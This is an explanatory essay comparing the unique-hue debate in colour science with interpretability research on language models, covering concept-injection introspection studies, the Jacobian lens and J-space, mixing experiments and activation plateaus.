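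Evidence from the brain fits a circle better. Arstila cites a monkey study in which the places of strongest activity in one visual area followed the order of the hue circle, with a single peak for orange just as for red. Matthen is more cautious and treats both structures as idealisations. Two colour charts each capture something about how colours look. The Natural Colour System, a Swedish chart, takes the unique hues as its fixed points. The Munsell system spaces colours by the smallest differences people can notice, and on its circle blue isn't opposite yellow.

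### Sparse coding of natural colours

Even if all hues have equal status in the brain, some may be better than others for describing the colours in nature. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2025) reported in *Efficient coding of chromatic natural images reveals unique hues* that the unique hues are better for this purpose. Their full paper, *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), uses 503 images with more than 225 million pixels. They left out images with man-made objects, since people may have chosen their colours to suit human vision.

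They calculated how strongly each pixel would excite the three kinds of cone, which made each pixel a point in three dimensions. The axes of greatest variation were overall brightness and two axes like those of the cone-opponent cells. They rescaled these axes so that the data varied equally in every direction. The colours still didn't form a round cloud, because strong colours were much more common in some directions than they would be in a bell curve. On the L–M axis, the excess kurtosis was 27.

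Belsten and colleagues then looked for a small dictionary of directions that describes these colours well. As in SAE training, they minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which couldn't be negative. Instead of training an encoder, they searched for the best strengths for each colour. The directions they found depended on the size of the dictionary:

| Directions | Approximate colours |
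|---|---|
| 4 | red, yellow-green, bluish black, bluish white |
| 5 | red, yellow-green, blue, black, white |
| 6 | red, yellow, green, blue, black, white |
| 7 | red, yellow, green, blue, white, brown, dark blue or purple |
| 8 | red, yellow, green, blue, black, white, brown, violet |

With six directions, the dictionary matched Hering's four hues plus black and white. It described the images more accurately, and with smaller strengths, than either the cone-opponent axes or a set with teal, lime, orange and purple. Rotating its four hues together around the colour circle made the dictionary perform worse.

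The red and green directions were almost never active for the same colour, even though they don't point in exactly opposite directions. For example, if two unit directions are 160 degrees apart, activating both at strength 1 adds 2 to the penalty but produces a vector of length only 0.35, because they mostly cancel out. A third direction pointing the same way as this vector could produce it and add only 0.35 to the penalty. So red and green can exclude each other even though each has its own direction and no single process connects them.

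This is good evidence that Hering's hues suit the colours of natural scenes, but it doesn't make them the only possible primitives. The images don't fix the number of directions at six, and with eight, violet is as much a primitive as green. Belsten and colleagues single out six because only that dictionary gives three pairs of opposites, which is the pattern they wanted to explain. The result may also depend on the rescaling, since stretching the axes changes the angles between directions. Belsten and colleagues argue that the brain plausibly does a similar rescaling, and they found the same general arrangement in each of the five image collections they had combined.

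The study also involved no new observers. It is linked to perception because its results resemble earlier measurements, including the finding that people use "red" and "blue" for a wider range of hues than "green" and "yellow". Belsten and colleagues suggest a more direct test. If people have learned which colours are common in nature, their judgements of a colour they see unclearly should shift towards the common ones. Such a shift would show that natural colours influence what people see, but it could occur whether or not any hue is primitive.

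## Directions a language model can report on

Researchers can add a concept's vector to a language model's activations and ask the model what it notices. This is close to setting a person's experience directly and comparing it with their report, which colour scientists can't do, so they have to rely on what people say they see. If the model can report some directions but not others, the reportable ones are privileged in a functional sense. This kind of privilege doesn't depend on the coordinate axes or on whether a feature has parts.

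### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran this test, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. In the main test, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about.

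A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought and identified the right concept. The claim also had to come before the word appeared in the model's answer, because otherwise the model might have worked out the concept by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

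Lindsey tested whether injecting a vector simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The number of yes answers didn't rise. Random vectors had an effect only at a strength of 8, compared with 2 in the main test, and even then Opus 4.1 reported something in just 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern.

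A vector can also affect what a model writes without the model reporting it. For example, after being injected with a vector for "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting any thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In Lindsey's main test, the injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The model could then detect the injection only through traces in its stored representations of that exchange.

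When the prompt asked the model directly, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document made detection less accurate in Llama 3.3 70B, so a failure to report an injection may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

Injections barely affected answers to simple factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than answers to the question about injections did, so part of the effect may be a general change in how the model answers when it is uncertain.

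Naming the concept is harder to explain in this way. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.9% and "death" 89% when each was the correct answer, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17. These figures come from a layer near the end of the network, and the signal weakens in the last few layers, so the model's actual answers would be less informative.

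The model failed to identify the "cats" and "bread" vectors, but when the researchers used the "cats" vector for ordinary steering, the model talked about cats spontaneously. A direction can therefore have a clear meaning and affect the output even though the model can't identify it in this test.

### Reporting where a change occurred

Answers to yes-or-no questions can be biased, so some researchers ask models where a change occurred. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none".

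The models located between 44% and 66% of injections on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that the models located well in earlier trials, so the rates for concepts in general are probably lower. The models still named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection. They located random vectors of the same length less often than guessing would.

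Zou and colleagues also traced how the reports arise. In each model, a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, reports became rarer, even if the router heads still carried the position.

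This suggests a mechanical reason why some directions are easier to report. The concepts that models located most accurately changed the gate heads' inputs in directions that those heads respond to strongly. The size of the changes differed less between concepts.

However, the location of an injected vector may be easy to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's answers 89.6%.

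Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37% of the time. A large change leaves traces that spread through even an untrained transformer. The model may only need to learn to detect those traces to answer correctly.

Half of the vectors in this experiment pointed in random directions. The model was right 89.6% of the time overall, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. These were four times as long as a typical activation, and the researchers added them to every token of a sentence, which may explain why the results differ from those for Zou and colleagues' random vectors. Under those conditions, a model can report the location of a change in almost any direction, so this ability is poor evidence that particular directions are privileged.

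### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. The paper uses a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which works backwards from what a model might say to find one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary.

Adding a small vector δ to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer's residual stream at position t′ ≥ t by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian matrix. Each entry of J is the rate at which one entry of the final layer's vector changes with one entry of h.

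The Jacobian for a single prompt includes effects that are peculiar to that prompt. For example, pushing an activation towards "France" may favour the word "Paris" if the prompt asks for a capital city, but not if it asks about cheese. To find what a direction tends to make the model say in general, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

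The unembedding matrix W turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. Multiplying W by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row per token, and each row is that token's J-lens vector. The inner product of this vector with an activation estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce the token, now or later in the text.

Here is an example with two dimensions. Let the unembedding rows for "dog" and "cat" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the averaged Jacobian have rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The J-lens vectors are then

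dog: 1 × (1, 0.5) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5)

cat: 0 × (1, 0.5) + 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1)

An activation of (2, 2) scores 3 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding to intermediate layers without the Jacobian, so it would score both words at 2. The two methods mostly agree in the last few layers, where little processing remains.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to look for concepts that a model has in its activations but doesn't write down. In one example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top token in several layers was "orange".

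A ranking like this can list many near-synonyms. A weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, chosen to come close to the activation, gives a shorter description. The weights can't be negative, and the sum usually has at most 25 terms. The J-space is the set of all such sums. In every layer, the nearest point in the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### Testing the J-space

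To test whether J-lens vectors affect reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to answer "soccer", they swapped its coordinates along the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", so that coordinates of 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 3. They left everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. The model then answered "rugby".

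Other directions that represent rugby might have worked just as well. To test this, the researchers built ordinary concept vectors using much the same method as Lindsey's. They split each vector into two parts, the best sum of 16 J-lens vectors they could find and the remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part, rescaled to the same size. Before each swap, the target was outside the model's ten most likely answers.

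| Directions swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target reached the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The rescaling favours the J-space part, which is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. But when the researchers injected each part into the model and asked it to report the thought, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

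The remainder's small effect might pass through the J-space, if later layers detect the concept and write it there. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiments with the relevant J-lens coordinates clamped to their normal values at every position and layer. The remainder's effect fell to zero for the swaps and nearly to zero for the injections.

Some of this follows from the method. The remainder of a best-fitting sum is at right angles to the vectors in the sum, so if these include the vector for "rugby", the remainder has, to a first approximation, no average effect on the model's tendency to say "rugby". The clamp also affects the result. In the last layers, a J-lens vector is close to the token's unembedding row, so clamping the coordinate in those layers nearly fixes the token's score and blocks almost any route to saying the word.

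The better evidence comes from cases where a model's reports don't match its other behaviour. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. Its reports therefore depended on what the swap changed, but the model must also represent the language in some way that the swap left intact.

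A model can also use a property without making it reportable, but the same property can become reportable when the task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the top J-lens tokens. When they asked for the part of speech before showing the same passage, "adjective" was among the top tokens.

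### Units supplied by the vocabulary

Even if the J-space is privileged for report, its directions need not be primitive. The method starts from the vocabulary and produces one vector per token, whether or not the model has a separate feature for that token. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a vector, while "sheepdog" may have none. A different vocabulary would give different vectors, even for a model that represented the same concepts.

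The sparse sums don't solve this problem. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, there is no unique way to write an activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, because the vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Limiting the sum to 25 vectors would guarantee uniqueness if every pair of vectors overlapped by less than 1/49, or about 0.02, but the vectors for "dog" and "Dog" almost certainly overlap by far more.

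A short list of tokens can describe an activation without identifying its parts. If a model's Einstein feature matched a sum of "physics" and "German", the match would show which words the feature promotes, but the feature might still be atomic. Most of the activation also lies outside the J-space, where there might be primitive features.

Butlin and colleagues think the J-space is unlikely to match the model's real set of accessible representations exactly. They find the evidence for such a set strong, but aren't convinced that it forms a unified stream with shared mechanisms. How the set's contents compete when inputs are mixed affects whether a model would report blends, as the next section discusses.

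### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the results in Qwen 3.6 27B for the same commentary. He computed the averaged Jacobian from 25 short prompts instead of 1,000. The results were mixed:

- Swapping J-lens vectors changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but the effect was weak.
- Instructions to think about something affected the J-lens readings with moderate success.
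- Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked.
- Tests on planning poetry and on arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker.

Nanda also tested questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Swapping the intermediate answer, "France", had some effect, but swapping the final answer, "Paris", always worked better. He suspects that his questions were too easy, because the vectors for France and Paris may be linearly related. If so, changing one partly changes the other. In Claude, swapping the intermediate answer worked better in the middle layers, which is evidence against this explanation for Claude. Nanda doesn't report repeating the comparison between the J-space part of a concept vector and the rest of the vector.

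Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. But he does not consider the method canonical, and he expects other tools, such as SAEs and probes, to reach the same memory. Concepts are unlikely to match tokens one to one. For example, a model that splits numbers into digits may still have a direction for twenty-two. Averaging slopes also gives noisy directions, and Nanda expects the noise to be a bigger problem when researchers use the directions to change a model than when they only read from it.

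What the J-lens can label depends on the model's vocabulary, as one of Nanda's findings shows. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does it mean", and these appeared in the J-lens when the model processed ambiguous text, such as puns and crossword clues. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although Nanda treats this result as preliminary. He suspects that English-language models have similar representations, but the J-lens can't label them if no single token fits.

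### Geometry around the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) proposes a different privileged direction, the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict. If that token is "Paris", Guda measures the rest of the residual stream relative to the row for "Paris". This reference direction changes with every prediction, unlike the fixed outlier coordinates that Adam helps produce.

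The analysis first removes each activation's component along the anchor, then compares the remainder across many prompts. The directions along which the remainder varies most form a group called D, the next most variable directions form S, and the rest form F. Guda applied this analysis to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

The anchor lay about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, which Guda finds striking because the final prediction depends on the anchor. These angles are not evidence that models keep the anchor separate from those axes, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually lies within about one degree of a right angle to any given axis.

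The D directions also occupied few dimensions, and their number didn't grow with the width of the model. Guda measured this with the participation ratio:

(λ1 + λ2 + ...)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ...)

Each λ is the variance along one axis. Four axes with equal variance give a ratio of 4, and a single dominant axis gives a ratio near 1. For short questions, the ratio averaged 3.97 across ten instruction-tuned models. These questions came in 14 groups of close variants, and the differences between 14 group averages can span at most 13 dimensions, however wide the model is. With more varied prompts, the comparable figure rose to 13.6, so much of the low ratio seems to be due to the choice of prompts.

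Guda also scrambled the activations within each group of directions while the models wrote. According to Guda's summary on LessWrong, scrambling D changed the output at token 1.17 on average, and often changed the kind of answer the model gave. Scrambling S took effect at token 5.63, and scrambling 12 random directions took effect at token 22.86. But D contains the largest variation by construction, so scrambling it probably changes the activations more than scrambling random directions does. Guda acknowledges that the random control isn't entirely clean.

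It is also unclear how much the anchor contributes to these results. D is at right angles to the anchor, and Guda calls it "proximal" only because it has the most variance after the anchor is removed. The anchor was almost perpendicular to the main axes, so removing it should leave them nearly unchanged, and D is probably close to the ordinary principal components. The best evidence that the anchor matters comes from a measure of how folded the activations are. On the most varied prompts, ordinary principal components reproduced only 46% of the between-group difference that Guda found with the anchor.

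Guda's work is a preprint with public code. The most useful next test it suggests is to repeat the analysis with the directions of other tokens as anchors. If those gave the same pattern, the predicted token's direction would be special only because the model reads its prediction from it. Guda argues that the geometry already deserves to be called privileged, because a direction's place in the ordering predicts when and how scrambling it changes the output. But without the comparison between anchors, the variance of the directions may explain that result just as well.

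## What the absence of blended reports would show

Researchers could apply Hering's argument from missing blends to a language model by adding two concepts to its activations at once and prompting it to report what it detects. If none of its reports described a blend, one might conclude that the concepts have no parts.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose researchers inject the vectors for "red" and "yellow" together and ask the model about them many times. The answers could follow four patterns:

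| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| One content named | "red" every time |
| Both contents listed | "red and yellow" |
| Fused content named | "orange" |
| Answers alternate | "red" in some samples, "yellow" in others |

Only "orange" is a blended report. "Red and yellow" shows that both contents reached the answer without merging. A single answer of "red" could come from a model that always names red or from one that alternates, so researchers need many samples to tell the two apart.

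### From missing blends to primitive features

The argument has six steps:

1. Both contents are present in the model's activations when it answers.
2. If the contents could mix, the activations would then be in an intermediate state.
3. If the activations were in an intermediate state, the model would name a blend.
4. The model never names a blend.
5. The contents therefore can't mix.
6. Contents that can't mix have no parts, so they are primitive.

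Step 5 follows from the first four. Step 6 needs a further premise, because a thing that can't mix with others may still have parts.

### What happens with two contents

Step 4 is untested, as no published study appears to have injected two concepts at once and counted the blended reports. Lindsey injected one concept per trial, and later studies of injected thoughts have done the same. The prompt in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tells the model to expect a thought about "a specific word", which would encourage a model that detected two concepts to report only one.

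Scoring can also hide blends. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a language model judges whether each answer names the injected word or a closely related concept. If researchers injected "red" and "yellow" together, such a judge might accept "orange" as a correct report of either.

In one of their tests, Zou and colleagues combined outputs from two runs with injections at different positions. They took the gate heads' outputs from one run and the outputs of the router heads, which help select the position to report, from the other. The model usually named the position injected in the run that supplied the router heads' outputs. But it had to choose one of ten labels or "none", so it couldn't list both positions. The two sets of heads also do different jobs, so the test didn't compare the two contents on equal terms.

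A steering experiment in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) paired the topic of a request with a different, injected topic. It covered eight pairs, each at two layers and two strengths. The model recalled the true topic while its text stayed coherent, and recalled the injected one only when its text had broken down into repetition. In the case closest to a blend, it described the request as "a haiku about an antibiotic" but wrote a line of prose about a semiconductor, so it kept the two topics separate. However, the true topic came from the request itself, so the two topics weren't introduced in the same way.

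Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, steered a model towards poverty and femininity at the same time, and its text showed both themes. These themes are easy to combine, since a text can describe a poor woman. The model was continuing a text, not reporting on its own state, so this result doesn't test step 4 either.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also provides some evidence from inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. At one token, the J-lens ranked words for both topics near the top. Across tokens where one topic appeared in the top ten, the other did too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that measured the second topic in a separate prompt. The two topics therefore hardly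 interfered with each other. This resembles listing both contents, and it shows that the reportable part of a model's activations can hold more than one at a time.

### Mixing two countries

The same paper describes an experiment in which two contents did exclude each other. Each token enters a transformer as a vector called its embedding. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two:

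(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of countries A and B, and α is the weight on A. They increased α from 0 to 1 for each of 16 country pairs in each of 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and recorded the residual stream h at the country's position in every layer.

To see which country the activation was closer to, they measured how far it had moved along the line from B to A:

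share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The vectors h_A and h_B are the activations for the two unmixed countries in the same sentence and layer, so the share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. A share of 0.3 means the activation has moved 30% of the way from B to A.

In early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. Other measurements suggest that the J-space starts to carry meaningful content at about the same depth. Since calculating the share doesn't involve the J-lens, the jump can't be an artefact of that method.

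The J-lens readings changed at a similar depth. In very early layers, neither country ranked highly. A few layers later, a country's name appeared when the input was unambiguous but not when it was mixed. By 38% of the model's depth, a name appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. They measured this separately for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what was left after removing the 16 most active J-lens vectors. Both transitions sharpened mostly between 21% and 42% of the model's depth. The transition along the J-lens vectors was consistently somewhat sharper and reached its final sharpness earlier.

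An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation is halfway between the two countries, or that half are near one country and half near the other. To find out which, the researchers took the most ambiguous α for each pair of countries and looked at individual sentences. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space shares had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. In somewhat later layers, both had split, though the J-space shares split more cleanly.

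The sharp jumps could produce this split, so it adds less to the evidence than it might seem. Suppose each sentence has its own threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7. If each jump spans 0.1 in α, then at α = 0.5 only about a quarter of the sentences are mid-jump, and the rest are near one country or the other.

The share also measures position along only one direction. If pure B is at (0, 0) and pure A is at (1, 0), the point (0.1, 3) has a share of 0.1, even though it is far from both. Measuring the distance to each pure state would show whether the activation returns to one of them. The experiment measured only activations, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered if asked which country it had in mind.

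### All-or-none entry

Gurnee and colleagues designed the experiment to test a prediction of global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, people become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can access. It enters through "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying change in brain activity. A stimulus exactly at the threshold sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't.

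Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, wrote in an early draft of their commentary that ignition in the model "remains to be fully demonstrated". They proposed showing a model an image at different contrast levels and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. After seeing the country experiment, they kept their original statement but added that early layers represent the ambiguity and that the J-space then quickly settles on one possibility.

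The result seems to be partial evidence. In the country experiment, strengthening one country always weakens the other, so it tests how a model chooses between two contents. It doesn't test whether a single faint content enters the J-space all at once, as the experiment with images would. The split between sentences also differs from the human result, in which people respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions.

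### A graded state with pure reports

If we had only a model's reports and no measurements of its activations, we could easily mistake a graded state for an all-or-none one. Let w be the share of content A in the state and 1 − w the share of content B. Suppose the model gives each name a score of 20 times its content's share. It then turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers,

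P(A) = e^(20w) / (e^(20w) + e^(20(1 − w))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(2w − 1)))

The state can vary continuously, but the answers change abruptly around the midpoint:

| Share of A in the state, w | Samples that name A |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 88% |
| 0.60 | 98% |
| 0.70 | 99.97% |

At w = 0.6, two-fifths of the state is B, yet the model outputs A in 98% of samples. The rarer answer appears in more than 10% of samples only when w is between about 0.445 and 0.555. If researchers chose w at random, they would see that much variation in only 11% of cases. In the rest, at least 90% of samples would give the same answer.

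The abruptness depends on the factor of 20. With a factor of 2, the model would name A in only 60% of samples at w = 0.6. It would still never name a blend, because none of the available answers describes one. Step 3 of the argument therefore fails with either factor.

### Exclusive contents can have parts

The country experiment doesn't have this problem, because it measured activations directly. From the middle layers on, the representations of the two countries do seem to exclude each other. But this supports step 5, not step 6, because two representations can exclude each other even if each is made up of many parts.

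Similarly, a model might represent France by adding up directions for the French language, Paris and the euro. If a later step strengthens whichever country's set of directions is already stronger and suppresses the other, the share will jump from 0 to 1 as α increases, whether each set contains one direction or fifty. Under the statistical rule, too, contents that never occur together are separate pieces of a larger feature, but each piece may have parts of its own.

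The results suggest that the difference between two countries has more than one part. If it were a single direction, each country's share would be the same inside and outside the J-space. But halfway through the model, the J-space mostly represented one country, while much of the rest of the activation had not yet shifted clearly toward either. At least two parts of the activation can therefore change separately at that depth.

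When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors of two countries, the model's answers to factual questions followed the swap in 42 of 48 cases. This could be because the model looks up facts such as the capital from a single "France" feature, or because the J-lens vector combines several features that each affect some of the answers. A better test would use separate probes for a country's language, currency and capital in the mixing experiment. If the probes switched at different values of α, the state would have parts, but if they always switched together, it could still have parts that this experiment can't distinguish.

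### Blends without composite features

The reverse inference fails too, because a model could name a blend even if all its features were atomic. Suppose it has three directions:

France: (1, 0, 0)

Germany: (0, 1, 0)

Belgium: (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)

None of the three directions is a weighted sum of the other two. When France and Germany are both active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1, 0), and the only weighted sum of the directions that equals it is France plus Germany. But its inner products with the directions are 1 for France, 1 for Germany and 1.2 for Belgium. If the model multiplies these by 20 and turns them into probabilities as before, it outputs "Belgium" in 96% of samples.

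Belgium is a third feature whose direction happens to lie near the sum of the two countries' directions, though someone who saw only the answers might think the model had blended them into a country between the two. A model names whichever of its words best fits the activation, so we can't tell directly from the presence or absence of blended reports whether its features have parts.

### Other reasons for missing blends

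Even the conclusion that two contents can't mix has several rivals, and researchers could test each of them.

The model may not report a blend because it lacks a word for it. "Orange" names a blend of red and yellow, but there is no similar word for a blend of France and Germany. The J-lens is also limited when a concept has no token of its own. Researchers could compare pairs whose blend has a common name with pairs whose blend doesn't. They could also ask the model to rate how much of each concept is present from 0 to 10, as in hue scaling. If the model only lacks the word, its ratings should change gradually with the mixture even when the names it gives don't.

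The process that turns scores into words may hide a graded state, as in the toy model. One can check this without sampling any answers by calculating log(P(A)/P(B)) from the model's probabilities. In the toy model, this log ratio equals 20(2w − 1), so it rises in a straight line from −20 to 20 as w goes from 0 to 1. If the state had already switched before the model chose its words, the ratio would jump instead.

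Some categories also exclude one another in reality. In "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the missing word could be France or Germany, but no country is both. A model trained on ordinary text could learn to settle on one, whatever its representation of each is made of. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiment with properties that come in degrees, such as age or temperature. If the model's reports change smoothly for these properties but jump between countries, the jump probably reflects what the model has learned about countries. The steering experiment on days of the week, in which a model could use positions between the days, gives some reason to expect such a difference.

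Limited capacity might push out one of the contents. When a model read a list of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues found only about six of them in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. So the J-space seems to have room for many related words but few unrelated ones.

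The experiment with fruits and farm animals showed that the limit can be more than one content. A calculation competes more strongly for space. When the model had to think about one topic and work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the topic and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer also reached the J-lens's top five in only 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. A direct test would add an unrelated task to a two-concept injection. If limited capacity explains the missing blends, the model should then list both concepts less often and more often name just one.

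Finally, the inputs are unnatural. No token has an embedding halfway between those of two countries, so the model has never had to process one. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that models treat artificial activations differently from natural ones. The researchers compared real activations with random ones that had the same mean and covariance, measuring how each kind changed in length from layer to layer. Natural activations usually grew, while artificial ones shrank in many layers. In the best layers of three models, this difference separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997.

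As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones, which suggests the model moves unfamiliar activations towards familiar ones. This could turn a mixture of two countries into one of them. Researchers could apply the same measure to mixed embeddings and compare the results with those for naturally ambiguous text. If natural ambiguity leaves the model in an intermediate state and artificial mixtures don't, the jump is probably a reaction to unfamiliar input.

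### Flat regions of activation space

A more general reason to expect jumps is that many natural activations sit in a flat region, often called an activation plateau, where small changes hardly affect the model's later layers. Moving from one plateau to another produces a sudden change even if neither activation represents anything primitive.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied these regions in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), using a method close to the country experiment. For each pair of prompts, they replaced the activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations and measured how much the final layer's activation changed. They tested 50 mixtures per pair in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

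One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. The researchers think that each pair of similar prompts lies within one flat region, while dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

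Janiak and colleagues also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books. Models with random weights showed almost no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and in larger models. Models therefore seem to learn these regions. The results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

These results are a serious problem for the argument from missing blends. Nobody would call the activations for "was very" and "was in" primitive, since each carries information about a whole sentence. If the same kind of jump separates them as separates two countries, the jump between countries isn't evidence that "France" is primitive. The obvious control is to run the country experiment on pairs of arbitrary words and on pairs whose members clearly have parts, and compare how sharp the jumps are.

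Finlayson and colleagues found that flat regions, where the output changes slowly, can correspond to broad kinds of behaviour, such as refusing a request or writing in Chinese. Neither behaviour seems to be primitive. They moved activations around circles centred on the origin and measured how quickly the output changed. Natural activations lay in separate flat regions, with fast change between them, whereas artificial activations usually shared one. Llama 3 8B Instruct had one flat region for complying with a request and another for refusing it. When the user asked why the sky is blue, moving only the first token of the response into the refusal region made the model refuse. Activations for English, Chinese and Greek text also lay in three separate regions.

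According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), activations built from SAE features lack the flat regions, or plateaus, that surround natural ones. An injected pair of concepts might therefore behave differently from a state that the model reaches by reading text.

### Whether mixtures need a larger push

Flat regions could still provide evidence of privileged directions if they are easier to leave in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the effect near the end of the model passed a threshold. They compared single directions with mixtures of two such directions. They built their main candidate directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

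For two perpendicular directions, let x and y be the amounts by which a mixture moves along each. Let x1 and y1 be the amounts needed to cross the threshold along each direction alone. They fitted the points where mixtures crossed the threshold to

(x/x1)^p + (y/y1)^p = 1

If p is 2, the points form an ellipse, and neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, the model is more sensitive to the two directions than to mixtures of them. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for directions built from pairs of prompts and about 2 for random directions and principal components. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from an SAE also gave values above 2, though smaller ones.

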